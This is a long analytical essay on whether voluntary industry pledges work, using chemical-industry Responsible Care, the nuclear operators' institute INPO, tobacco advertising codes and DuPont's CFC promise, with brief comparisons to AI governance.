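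Certification became compulsory from 2005, and researchers have found no clear benefit from it. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at other plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They detected no average effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

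The emissions result is less surprising given what the auditors certified. They checked that a company had a system for managing its environmental performance, but a company with an excellent system could still set itself an easy target. Auditors could only hold companies to what they had promised, and the promise still included no emission limit.

### Lobbying on the subjects of the pledge

The code on emergencies in the Chemical Manufacturers' Association's *Responsible Care* included "to foster community right-to-know" in its goal, but the association fought right-to-know laws for years. According to *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998), a report for the campaign group US PIRG, it opposed the 1986 act that created the federal register of toxic releases. It also set up a fund to fight state ballot initiatives, at an expected cost to members of between $25 million and $70 million,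 according to one internal document. PBS found that the association drew on the fund five times from 1989, including against a right-to-know initiative in Ohio.

In 1995 the industry persuaded the House of Representatives to pass a bill that would have made it very hard for the EPA to keep 286 newly added chemicals on the register, but the bill did not become law. The association then sued over the additions and lost in 1997. If it had won, outsiders would have known less about members' releases, and studies like those of King and Lenox would have had less data to use.

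A former president of the association had invited the public to "track us". In 1998 campaigners telephoned 187 plants owned by members and asked seven basic questions. Only 42 plants answered them all, and at 72 the callers never reached anyone who could respond. The campaigners wanted a stronger law and had chosen the plants with the largest releases in each state, so although the survey was a simple test of the promise to be open, it may not represent the whole membership.

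Large chemical companies also promoted state laws that let a company keep the results of its own environmental audits secret, PBS reports in the same series. Supporters argued that companies would look harder for violations if they did not fear punishment for finding them. But a 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that the laws did not change how many companies disclosed and cleaned up violations.

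A law requiring openness was close to what members had already pledged, so the association's opposition is evidence that forestalling regulation was one of its aims. It also had other objections, including that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Givel (2007), in *Motivation of chemical industry social responsibility through Responsible Care*, went further after studying the association's formerly confidential documents. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger summarise his argument, the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Internal documents are good evidence of what the association's staff wanted, but they cannot establish what plant managers did with the programme, and the accident results suggest that some took it seriously. Phillips saw no conflict between the two purposes, writing that good performance by members made the association's advocacy "more effective and compelling".

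The pattern recurred with plant security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The association made its own security programme compulsory in 2002. Greenpeace's *238 Lobbyists Led the Chemical Industry Campaign Against Strong Laws and Regulations* reports that 238 lobbyists for the chemical industry and its allies registered to work against strong security legislation in 2007. "Strong" is the description used by Greenpeace, which was campaigning for such a law.

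The industry backed a Senate bill to reform the Toxic Substances Control Act, which governs the chemicals that companies may sell, while more than 450 environmental, consumer and health groups opposed the bill as too weak, according to an opinion article in HuffPost. Congress passed a reform in 2016. In *No, chemical industry, you can't have your cake and eat it too*, Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, credits many member companies with years of work towards strong legislation that would restore public confidence in their products, but complains that the association was supporting efforts in early 2017 to dismantle other health protections. An industry can want a credible regulator for its products and still resist rules that raise the cost of running its plants.

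### The accident-prevention rules, 2017 to 2026

The longest fight concerns the Risk Management Program, a set of binding rules under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments that requires plants holding dangerous chemicals to prevent and prepare for accidental releases. The American Chemistry Council (2024) says it has supported the programme with technical and policy advice from the start, but it has resisted each attempt to make the rules stricter.

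When the EPA tightened its accident-prevention rules in January 2017, the association sued, according to a brief published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018). The Trump administration paused key provisions and in 2019 rescinded or changed many of them. The Biden administration restored and expanded many in March 2024. Two months later, a coalition that included the association petitioned the EPA to reconsider the new rule and suspend it in the meantime. In February 2026, after Trump's return to office, the agency proposed to loosen the rules again, including the requirement that companies analyse safer technologies and alternatives (EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). It expects the changes to save companies roughly $240 million a year. Most of the lawsuits over the successive versions are still pending but dormant, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health,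 and Safety Update* (2026), and many of the 2017 provisions never took effect, so delay alone has spared companies much of the cost.

The association welcomed the 2026 proposal and cited Responsible Care in the same statement as proof of its members' commitment to safety (American Chemistry Council's *ACC Welcomes Chemical Safety Proposal*, 2026). It said "decades of success" had helped reduce chemical incidents by 80 per cent, but did not give a starting year or say which incidents it counted. A news digest, SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), reports that accidental releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 per cent in recent years. Both figures could be correct, since they may cover different events, companies and periods.

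Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study is better evidence for the association's claim about safety, but it gives little support for loosening the rules. They studied plants that were subject to federal inspections and penalties throughout, and they advise treating self-regulation as a complement to regulation. A group of state attorneys general has formally opposed the proposal. In August 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane expected the final rule before the end of the year (Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Sidley expects the losing side to sue again.

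## Nuclear operators: inspection by their own institute

Chemical companies in Responsible Care at first graded their own progress. American nuclear operators made a more demanding promise. They founded an institute, let it inspect their plants, and agreed to fix the problems it found. Many of the inspectors were on loan from other power companies.

The promise followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that meeting federal regulations was not enough and that the industry should also "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979.

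Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* was the first in-depth account of the institute and drew on more than a hundred interviews. He describes safety before the accident as appalling and the institute as a powerful force for change after it. The title fits because another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all the companies.

### Ratings, insurance and the regulator

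Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the institute, which had 22 members in January 2025. That month, the institute described its methods in a chapter for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The commission is the federal regulator, and its inspectors check whether a plant obeys the law, while the institute's teams judge it against standards that often go further. The teams present their findings to the utility's chief executive and give the plant a numerical rating. In 1991 they visited each plant about every 17 months.

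The institute has no legal authority, but a bad rating has consequences. Fellow chief executives, who make up most of the institute's board, learn of it. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, receives the inspection reports and considers the rating when setting premiums. If a company does not respond, the institute's head can go to its chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership. Responsible Care also threatened expulsion, but it had no inspectors and no insurer to back it up.

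If the institute's staff learn that a plant has broken a federal rule, they tell the utility to report it. If the utility does not, the institute must make sure that the regulator, the NRC, finds out. Jim Ellis, then the institute's president, told an inquiry in 2010 that in its first 15 years the institute had persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had resolved safety problems (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*).

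### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

The best-documented test of these powers was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Zack Pate, then the institute's president, described the history in a confidential letter to the company's directors in January 1988. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

| Date | The institute | The NRC |
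|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and tells the chief executive | |
| January 1986 | Reports the plant's lowest possible rating, a 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Criticises management's "defensive attitude"; a senior official writes to the chief executive |
| November 1986 | Raises the rating to 4 | Its chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut after reports of operators asleep on duty |
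| August and September 1987 | Warns directors that improvements are unlikely to last; returns the rating to 5 | Rejects the company's claim that the trouble lay mainly at the plant |
| January 1988 | Tells directors that nobody at headquarters seems to have answered for the failure | |

The institute had identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its warnings had not solved it. By the middle of 1986, both the institute and the regulator had told the chief executive that his managers were failing, yet the plant kept running. The institute even raised the plant's rating a few months before the shutdown, although the company's own investigation later heard allegations that nearly every control room operator had been inattentive or asleep at some point in the preceding months.

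Six contract engineers from General Electric exposed the sleeping. The company had brought them in in late 1986 to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. They first complained to the company's management, without success, and then went to the NRC. In December 1987, after resisting strongly, the company let the institute read its interviews with staff. At least one interviewee described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and other times when operators played video games or fought with rubber bands.

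By then the company had removed or otherwise disciplined shift superintendents, operators and the plant manager. Pate wrote that operators would conclude they were scapegoats, and called their conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, five days after forwarding the letter, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The chairman and chief executive, J. L. Everett, was still in office that month and signed the company's restart plan.

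The letter probably hastened Austin's departure, but he was also under other pressure. The state's governor had petitioned for public hearings on the company's management, and the shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million. That was about 46 times the $1.25 million fine the NRC imposed in August, its largest ever (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). The company didn't give the NRC a comprehensive response until April 1988, after what an NRC assessment called "considerable prodding" by the agency and outside organisations. The NRC allowed the plant to restart a year later.

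Pate and the NRC also disagreed about the remedy. The company planned to add several layers of independent checks, partly because the NRC wanted them. Pate thought so many checks would undermine the managers who were supposed to be in charge. He pointed out that operators had resented the General Electric engineers, who had also been the ones to tell the NRC what was happening.

### The fight over a training rule

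While the institute was pressing Philadelphia Electric to improve, it was helping the industry resist a binding rule on training. The Kemeny commission had identified poor training as a major source of risk, and a law that took effect in January 1983 gave the NRC a year to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance". In February 1984 the agency's staff proposed a rule under which each utility would work out what its employees needed to know for their jobs, and the NRC would judge whether the training was adequate.

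The institute had already begun accrediting training programmes. Its retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, told the commissioners that a rule would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt", according to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*, an official history of the dispute. An industry committee warned that under a rule, companies would meet the legal minimum and stop trying to exceed it. But one commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, concluded from the industry's lobbying over a related requirement on operators' experience that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

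The industry made a firmer pledge under the threat of a rule. In December 1984 the industry committee promised that every plant fuelled before 1985 would have ten key training programmes ready for accreditation within a year. The next month a senator introduced a bill to create a national training academy. In March 1985 the NRC endorsed the institute's accreditation and postponed a rule for at least two years. The institute opened its own academy that September, and within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. Pate promised to name publicly any utility that missed its deadline.

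Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought Congress had ordered something stronger. It first sued in 1986, but the judges dismissed the case because the group was too late to challenge the 1985 policy and too early to challenge the NRC's refusal to write a rule. It won a second case, *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, in which Wald (1990) held for the court that the NRC had to set mandatory criteria for training programmes.

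The case depended on a badly drafted sentence in the law, which allowed "guidance" as an alternative to regulations but required either one to establish "instructional requirements". The court decided that a suggestion could not be a requirement. Four other judges on the court thought that this reading ignored the word "or". The industry appealed to the Supreme Court, and the government supported the industry's arguments in a brief, the Justice Department's *Nuclear Management and Resources Council, Inc. v. Public Citizen* (1990). In the same brief, the government disclosed that the NRC hoped to comply while keeping "most of the policy statement's flexibility". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

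The NRC largely got what it wanted. In 1991 the commissioners unanimously rejected their staff's first draft as too prescriptive. The final rule was published in April 1993, more than nine years after Congress's deadline. It required every plant to base its training on a systematic analysis of each job. Accredited programmes already did this, and the agency expected none of them to have to change. The NRC would inspect training only when it had reason to suspect a problem. Even so, the rule turned the utilities' promise into a legal duty, and the institute published its accreditation criteria so that the NRC could refer to them.

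Accreditation continued after the rule was adopted, and members still have to maintain accredited programmes. The warning that regulation would end the industry's own efforts therefore proved wrong, at least for a rule this mild. The 1984 proposal might have been more disruptive, but it took the same general approach as the rule that companies later accepted. The industry's opposition to a rule so close to its own pledge suggests that the pledge was meant to forestall regulation, but the industry kept the pledge after the dispute ended.

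The institute does not lobby to promote nuclear power, and Ellis has said that it cannot act as the industry's advocate. But it has taken part in arguments about regulation. After the training dispute, it accused NRC regional staff of intruding on the management of many plants, and the NRC's chairman asked for an internal investigation (Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*).

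### Why plants shut down less often

Ellis told the 2010 inquiry that a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the 1980s, and that by 2010 the average reactor had no such shutdowns. Ellis also reported that output had risen from about 63 to 91 per cent of the maximum possible, and that workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. The gains have largely lasted, although shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. The institute and its members took steps to reverse the increase.

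It is hard to say how much of this the institute caused. Researchers studying the chemical industry could compare members of its scheme with similar plants outside it, but every American nuclear operator joined the institute, which left no such comparison group. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the government also tightened its rules and enforced them more strictly after the accident. In the early 1980s the NRC was making roughly 6,000 inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) is very critical of the NRC but credits the agency's interventions with restoring a healthy attitude to safety at several plants.

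The owners also had a financial motive, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Operators and engineers would have learned from experience anyway, though the institute helped by circulating reports of problems elsewhere. The institute probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, because its work closely matched what improved, but nobody has measured that share.

### Davis-Besse and the cost of secrecy

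A plant can also run reliably while a serious danger builds up. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure cooling water. Both the institute and the NRC had been inspecting the plant during the years the damage developed. In a 2004 report, reprinted in a U.S. Senate hearing record, the GAO called on the NRC to deal with the issues behind the shutdown "more aggressively and comprehensively".

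Equipment failures and operator errors had already disabled the plant's feedwater system in the mid-1980s, even though an NRC team had examined the plant's management controls in 1984. The agency responded by creating detailed hardware inspections. Checks on management can miss failing equipment, as can the audits later used in Responsible Care.

Because the institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential, outsiders cannot readily tell whether its inspectors missed the corrosion in 2002 or the company ignored a warning. The institute argues that secrecy makes its inspections useful. It says that employees speak more freely when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and that a report measuring a plant against a standard of excellence can make a plant that complies with the law look dangerous. A federal court accepted part of this argument in 1990, when it allowed the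 NRC to withhold the institute's reports on safety events.

But the institute's secrecy reduced what the NRC told the public. GAO found that over two years the NRC had dropped about 12 planned safety notices because the institute had already alerted the industry. Unlike the NRC's notices, the institute's were not public. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so the public lost roughly one in sixteen, although much of the underlying information was available in the utilities' own reports. In 1982 the NRC had also cut back one type of management inspection because the institute was doing similar work. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still substituting the institute's evaluations for its own inspections in 1991, but recommended that it publish its notices even when the institute had already alerted the industry.

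Public Citizen compared some of the institute's secret reports with the NRC's public ones and found problems that the regulator had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed (Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*). Peach Bottom also weakens the case for secrecy, because the company's leadership stayed in place through three years of private warnings, and its president resigned only after the institute's criticism had become public. But the inspectors might have learned less if the staff had expected the reports to be published.

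### A model for other industries

Ellis spoke in 2010 to the inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. The inquiry's co-chairman, William Reilly, called the nuclear institute a great success as a complement to government regulation and "not a substitute for" it. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons each from nuclear power and aviation, and credits industry bodies with a key role in making both industries safer. Its recommendations are for national regulators as well as AI companies' own safety groups. Those groups may lack the common insurer and the federal inspectors that nuclear operators have.

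Those federal inspections may now become lighter. The NRC gave 90 of the country's 95 reactors its top rating for 2025 (Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026)). The president has ordered the agency to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens", and NRC staff have proposed changes to reactor inspections. The institute has only ever policed its members alongside a strong regulator, so any large cut in federal inspection would test how much its influence depends on that regulator.

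## Tobacco companies: codes written to avoid laws

On paper, American cigarette makers went further than the nuclear operators in accepting penalties. In 1964 they gave a former state governor the power to fine any of them $100,000 for an advertisement that broke their new code. The code had little effect, and its enforcement arrangements did not last.

Cigarette companies made three major pledges between 1954 and 2001. Lawsuits forced them to release many of their internal documents, which makes it possible to compare their public promises with what they wrote to one another.

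### The Frank Statement of 1954

The tobacco companies made their first pledge more in response to frightened customers than to any bill. In 1953, as news spread of research linking smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette consumption fell for the first time in 20 years. In July it was 11 per cent lower than a year before, according to *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's thesis on cigarette advertising. The companies had added to the alarm, because each brand's advertisements implied that the other brands were harmful.

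That year the presidents of five companies agreed that no company would suggest its cigarettes were less risky than a rival's, according to the Department of Justice's 2010 brief to the Supreme Court, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers with a combined circulation of over 43 million. Krugman gives these figures in *Written Direct*, his testimony as the government's advertising expert in a later fraud trial.

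In the statement, the companies told readers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They accepted their customers' health as "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to cooperate closely with public health officials and to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", led by scientists of unimpeachable integrity.

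By then the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, as Kessler (2006) found in her ruling in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* But she also accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964. The claim that nobody had proved the link was therefore arguable in 1954. It was no longer arguable ten years later, yet the companies went on calling the matter an open question for more than forty years.

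The tobacco companies did set up a research committee and fund it for decades, and at trial they argued that they had meant their promises and kept them. But in 1974 Lorillard's director of research told its president that the jointly funded programmes had been selected for purposes such as public relations and the companies' position in lawsuits, rather than to meet scientific goals. Four years later Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the committee had begun "as a public relations effort". He was writing 24 years after it was founded, so his memo is better evidence of what the companies later believed than of what the founders intended. Company lawyers also directed some of the research, and the companies cited the results without saying that they had paid for them.

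The companies therefore spent the money they had promised but broke their promise to be objective. The promise to put health first probably never governed their decisions. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the aim of keeping the question open was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

### An advertising code in place of a warning

Tobacco companies made their second pledge when a binding rule was close. In January 1964 a committee reporting to the Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes disease. Cigarette shipments that February were 8.8 billion lower than a year earlier. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, proposed to require a health warning on every pack and in every advertisement. It also suggested that the industry write a code to limit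 advertising's appeal to young people.

According to Pontius, the industry argued at the FTC's hearings in March that the agency had no authority to issue such rules and that "regulation of this sort is the job of Congress", where tobacco-growing states had powerful allies. Its lawyers also told the agency that the companies had been working on an advertising code, which Pontius thinks they offered to make the rule seem unnecessary.

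Nine manufacturers adopted the code that spring. It barred them from advertising in media directed primarily at people under 21, giving those people free samples, and promoting cigarettes on campuses. Models had to be at least 25 and look at least that old. Advertisements could not feature athletes or suggest that smoking was essential to success or sexual attraction, and any health claim needed scientific support or a disclaimer. An administrator with no financial interest in tobacco had "complete and final authority" to decide whether an advertisement complied, and could fine a company $100,000 for each violation and make the violation public. The companies chose Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, as administrator.

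These terms were much tougher than those of Responsible Care. Antitrust law was a worry here too. The cigarette makers' lawyers raised it with the Justice Department, but the companies went ahead without waiting for an answer.

Some people in the industry expected the code to change little. The advertising manager of U.S. Tobacco predicted no change, and an executive at one of American Tobacco's agencies said it had already been following the code's provisions for eight months. Philip Morris, however, expected to cancel a column it sponsored in college newspapers.

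The code won over some critics. Morris Udall, a congressman who had attacked the industry for luring young people into smoking, said it deserved "commendation for taking such a big stride". Paul Fino, who had introduced his own anti-smoking bill, called the code a step in the right direction. Senator Maurine Neuberger also praised it at first, but by June she was citing its failure to require a warning as proof of how little the industry would do voluntarily. The code did not change the FTC's position. When a House committee pressed the agency's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, to drop the warning rule, he replied that the agency had already voted for it and handed out copies.

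In 1965 Congress passed a law that required a mild warning on packs, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", but none in advertisements. Advertisements did not have to carry the warning until 1972, when the FTC obtained orders against six companies, so the industry avoided half of the original proposal for about seven years. It is uncertain how much the code contributed to this outcome. It gave sympathetic legislators a reason to treat the industry leniently, but moving the decision from the FTC to Congress may have mattered more. Some legislators also wanted a national law because they feared that the FTC's rule would leave companies facing conflicting state and local requirements.

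### What the companies did under the code

The FTC reported in 1967 that the companies had made only minor changes to some advertisements, and that the themes and the overall impact were the same as before. Krugman compared the code with marketing plans and advertisements from the following decades:

| The code's promise | What the companies planned or did |
|---|---|
| No advertising in media directed primarily at people under 21 | A 1977 plan for choosing where to advertise Kool, a Brown & Williamson brand, gave the target audience as people aged 16 to 25 |
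| No free samples for people under 21 | In 1989 Philip Morris sent women in red sports cars around Syracuse, New York, with free Marlboros, as part of a campaign aimed at smokers aged 18 to 24 |
| No smokers shown in strenuous sport | R.J. Reynolds advertised Vantage cigarettes with downhill ski racers and kayakers |
| No models who look younger than 25 | In a 1992 study, people guessed on average that models in two advertisements were 20 or 21 |

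The companies' expert, Michael Houston, argued that Krugman had misread the code and that it restricted only the media in which advertisements appeared, not marketing in general. On that reading, a campaign to win over 19-year-olds was allowed if it stayed out of magazines for teenagers. But in 1972 the companies' trade body, the Tobacco Institute, had made a broader public promise, saying the code prohibited "advertising, marketing and sampling directed at young people".

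Much of Krugman's evidence concerns people aged 18 to 20, whom Philip Morris's advertising agency regarded as adults of legal age. Targeting them broke the promise, but was less serious than recruiting children. But the Kool plan included 16-year-olds, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, quotes the line "the base of our business is the high school student" from a Lorillard document.

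The companies never defined "primarily", which let them choose a convenient test. Through the 1990s Philip Morris judged whether *Rolling Stone* was a magazine for young people by its subscribers rather than its readers, and advertised Marlboro there. The company did not apply its promise in a meaningful way until 2000, 36 years after making it, when it began using figures on readers aged 12 to 17 and stopped advertising in the magazine.

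The administrator might have settled such questions much earlier. But the companies "quietly dismantled" the code's enforcement soon after adopting it and left enforcement out altogether when they revised the code in 1990, according to Richards, Tye and Fischer's *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (1996). A Lorillard lawyer told a colleague that the announcement of the 1990 code would come "with much fanfare and P.R." There seems to be no record of any company paying the $100,000 fine. Richards and colleagues conclude that the companies regularly violated the code's main provisions while citing it as a reason to avoid further regulation.

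### Project Cerberus

In the 1990s multinational tobacco companies used similar codes in other countries. With help from executives at British American Tobacco (BAT), R.J. Reynolds and Rothmans, the Indian industry promoted one before the health ministry introduced a bill in December 1994 to ban tobacco advertising. The industry said it wanted to work with India's advertising standards council but rejected the council's version of the code, which would have banned celebrity testimonials, according to *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*.

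In Lebanon, where the government was considering an advertising ban in 2000, industry representatives planned to list the marketing practices they could give up, "preferably voluntarily". They hoped this would "put the matter to bed" for many years, according to documents quoted in *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*. They thought they might have to make these concessions anyway if legislators threatened to act, which is close to the economists' model of forestalling.

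The largest attempt began in 1999, when the World Health Organization (WHO) was preparing a treaty on tobacco control. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* reports that companies internally called the treaty an "unprecedented challenge to the tobacco industry's freedom to continue doing business". BAT, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International responded with a plan called Project Cerberus. Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz (2008) found in *Project Cerberus* that the companies aimed to create a worldwide voluntary code as an alternative to the treaty. An independent body would audit compliance, and the companies would draw attention to preventing youth smoking.

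In September 2001 the companies announced the International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards without an independent auditor. The plan had included one, probably because the companies understood that a code without outside verification would be hard to believe. Without an auditor, outsiders had no regular way to check whether the companies were following the standards, so any judgment about compliance would be little more than a guess.

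The project failed to stop the treaty. The WHO's member states adopted it unanimously in May 2003, 20 months after the companies announced their standards, and it drew 168 signatories, as *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* records. By then researchers had been publishing findings from the industry's own documents for eight years, which may have made governments less willing to accept another code. But each country still had to pass its own laws under the treaty, so a voluntary code could remain useful to companies in national disputes.

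### The 2006 fraud ruling

In 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette companies under a racketeering law written to deal with organised crime. The trial lasted nine months and produced nearly 14,000 exhibits. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had defrauded smokers and potential smokers for more than 50 years through "false and fraudulent statements, representations, and promises". The Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* that she found fraud in most, but not all, of the areas the government had raised, and cleared Liggett, the smallest company.

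Kessler treated the Frank Statement as the public start of the scheme. She also found that the companies had spent enormous sums tracking young people's behaviour while the Tobacco Institute denied that the companies marketed to them. On appeal, the companies said they were not challenging any of her findings of fact. They argued instead that the Constitution protected their statements, including their attempts to influence government. In 2009 the appeals court unanimously rejected this defence because the Constitution does not protect deliberately false statements.

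The court found the companies liable because they had deceived their customers and their senior executives knew it. The ruling did not make it illegal to break a voluntary pledge, so a company that made a promise sincerely and later gave it up would have a much better defence. Without internal documents, the government would have struggled to distinguish such a company from one that had lied.

The companies behaved little better under a binding agreement. In 1998 they signed a settlement with American states that restricted their marketing, and the appeals court found that they began to evade its terms "almost immediately". This helped persuade the courts that the fraud was likely to continue. Kessler ordered the companies to stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "low tar", to keep their documents open to the public, and to publish statements correcting what they had said about the dangers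 of smoking. After years of further litigation, the first of these statements appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

### What the documents can prove

Outsiders seldom see direct evidence of why a company made a pledge, but the tobacco record is much fuller than the chemical makers' because two legal settlements in 1998 and Kessler's ruling required the companies to publish documents they had handed over in lawsuits. Some of these documents discuss the purpose of voluntary codes. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025), a 1989 planning document for a major British-based company shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements were ineffective. The companies promoted them anyway, to prevent mandatory rules and gain credibility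 with governments.

The record still has gaps because companies have withheld some papers as confidential or legally privileged and, as Kessler found, destroyed others. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, a study of the industry's dealings with a scientific committee, acknowledges that written records alone could not establish that the companies' efforts had caused a particular outcome. Nor can such records alone establish that the 1964 code affected the law that followed it.

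### How far the comparison goes

Cigarettes harm people who use them as the maker intends, whereas a chemical plant can leak less and still sell the same product, and a reactor that avoids accidents earns more. Even if every company had fully obeyed the 1964 code, adults would have kept dying from smoking. Only ending cigarette sales could have removed the harm, and no company promised to do that.

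The companies also had an unusually strong reason to break their promises about young people. Most new smokers were under 18, and the industry needed them to replace customers who quit or died. A code that kept young people from smoking would have gradually shrunk the market. Companies in most other industries can keep a safety pledge without losing their future customers, so tobacco is a poor guide to how often pledges fail elsewhere.

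*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* (2021) points to strong evidence that makers of other unhealthy products have used tactics similar to those of tobacco companies, although these makers often say that tobacco is a special case. This does not show that they had the same intentions. But few of them have had to open their files to the public, so the absence of incriminating memos is not evidence of good faith either.

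## DuPont and the ozone layer: a promise to stop if the evidence came in

In 1975 DuPont, an American chemical company, promised to stop making one of its products if evidence showed it was harmful. It disputed the evidence for about thirteen years before announcing that it would stop, whereas tobacco companies disputed the evidence against cigarettes for more than forty. Some AI companies have also made conditional pledges like DuPont's.

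DuPont sold a family of chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), under the name Freon. They are not flammable or toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

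### The wording of the promise

On 30 June 1975 DuPont said in a *New York Times* advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production" of any chlorofluorocarbons that "reputable evidence" showed to cause "a health hazard through depletion of the ozone layer". *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper that is very critical of the company, quotes the advertisement. That year DuPont officials also stated the condition as credible research showing "a significant threat to health or the environment". This second version would also cover environmental harm such as damage to crops.

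The advertisement did not name anyone to judge the evidence, which left the decision to DuPont. It did not specify whether a well-supported prediction was enough or someone had to measure a loss of ozone. It also set no deadline, so the company could have accepted the evidence and still taken twenty years to stop.

Sixteen days later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's board chairman calling the ozone theory "a load of rubbish". The company asked Congress to wait two or three years for research that it and other chemical makers were funding. The request was defensible in 1975. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the dispute.

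Customers acted before DuPont or the government did. Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays in June 1975 and other large brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the government banned most remaining uses in spray cans. Most European governments did not, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the global market as a result. This left DuPont with idle capacity and low prices, and it strongly disliked rules that applied only to American companies.

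### Lobbying, and the end of research on substitutes

After the academy predicted an ozone loss of 16 per cent, the EPA proposed on 7 October 1980 to freeze emissions from the other uses of CFCs (Nangle, 1989, *Stratospheric Ozone*). DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together CFC producers and the businesses that bought from them. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) calls this a masterstroke because small firms in every congressional district could influence legislators more than a few large chemical companies could. Senator John Chafee remembered "a parade of CFC users" warning him about their refrigeration businesses.

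The EPA never completed the rule, and in 1983 it told Congress that it had no immediate plans to regulate CFCs further. Linden gives the alliance part of the credit. Maxwell and Briscoe think the public had already lost interest and the lobbying was unnecessary. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, and his first head of the EPA regarded ozone loss as a scare story. The rule was probably already in trouble when the alliance lobbied against it.

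The science became less alarming too. In 1982 and 1983 the academy lowered its estimate of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. One section of the 1983 report suggested that losses might be modest if CFC production stayed flat, and DuPont's representatives told scientists at meeting after meeting that the market was "mature". When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in 1984 that it was growing, a DuPont manager attacked him as irresponsible. Cicerone was right. Output was rising by roughly 7 per cent a year, fast enough to double in about ten years.

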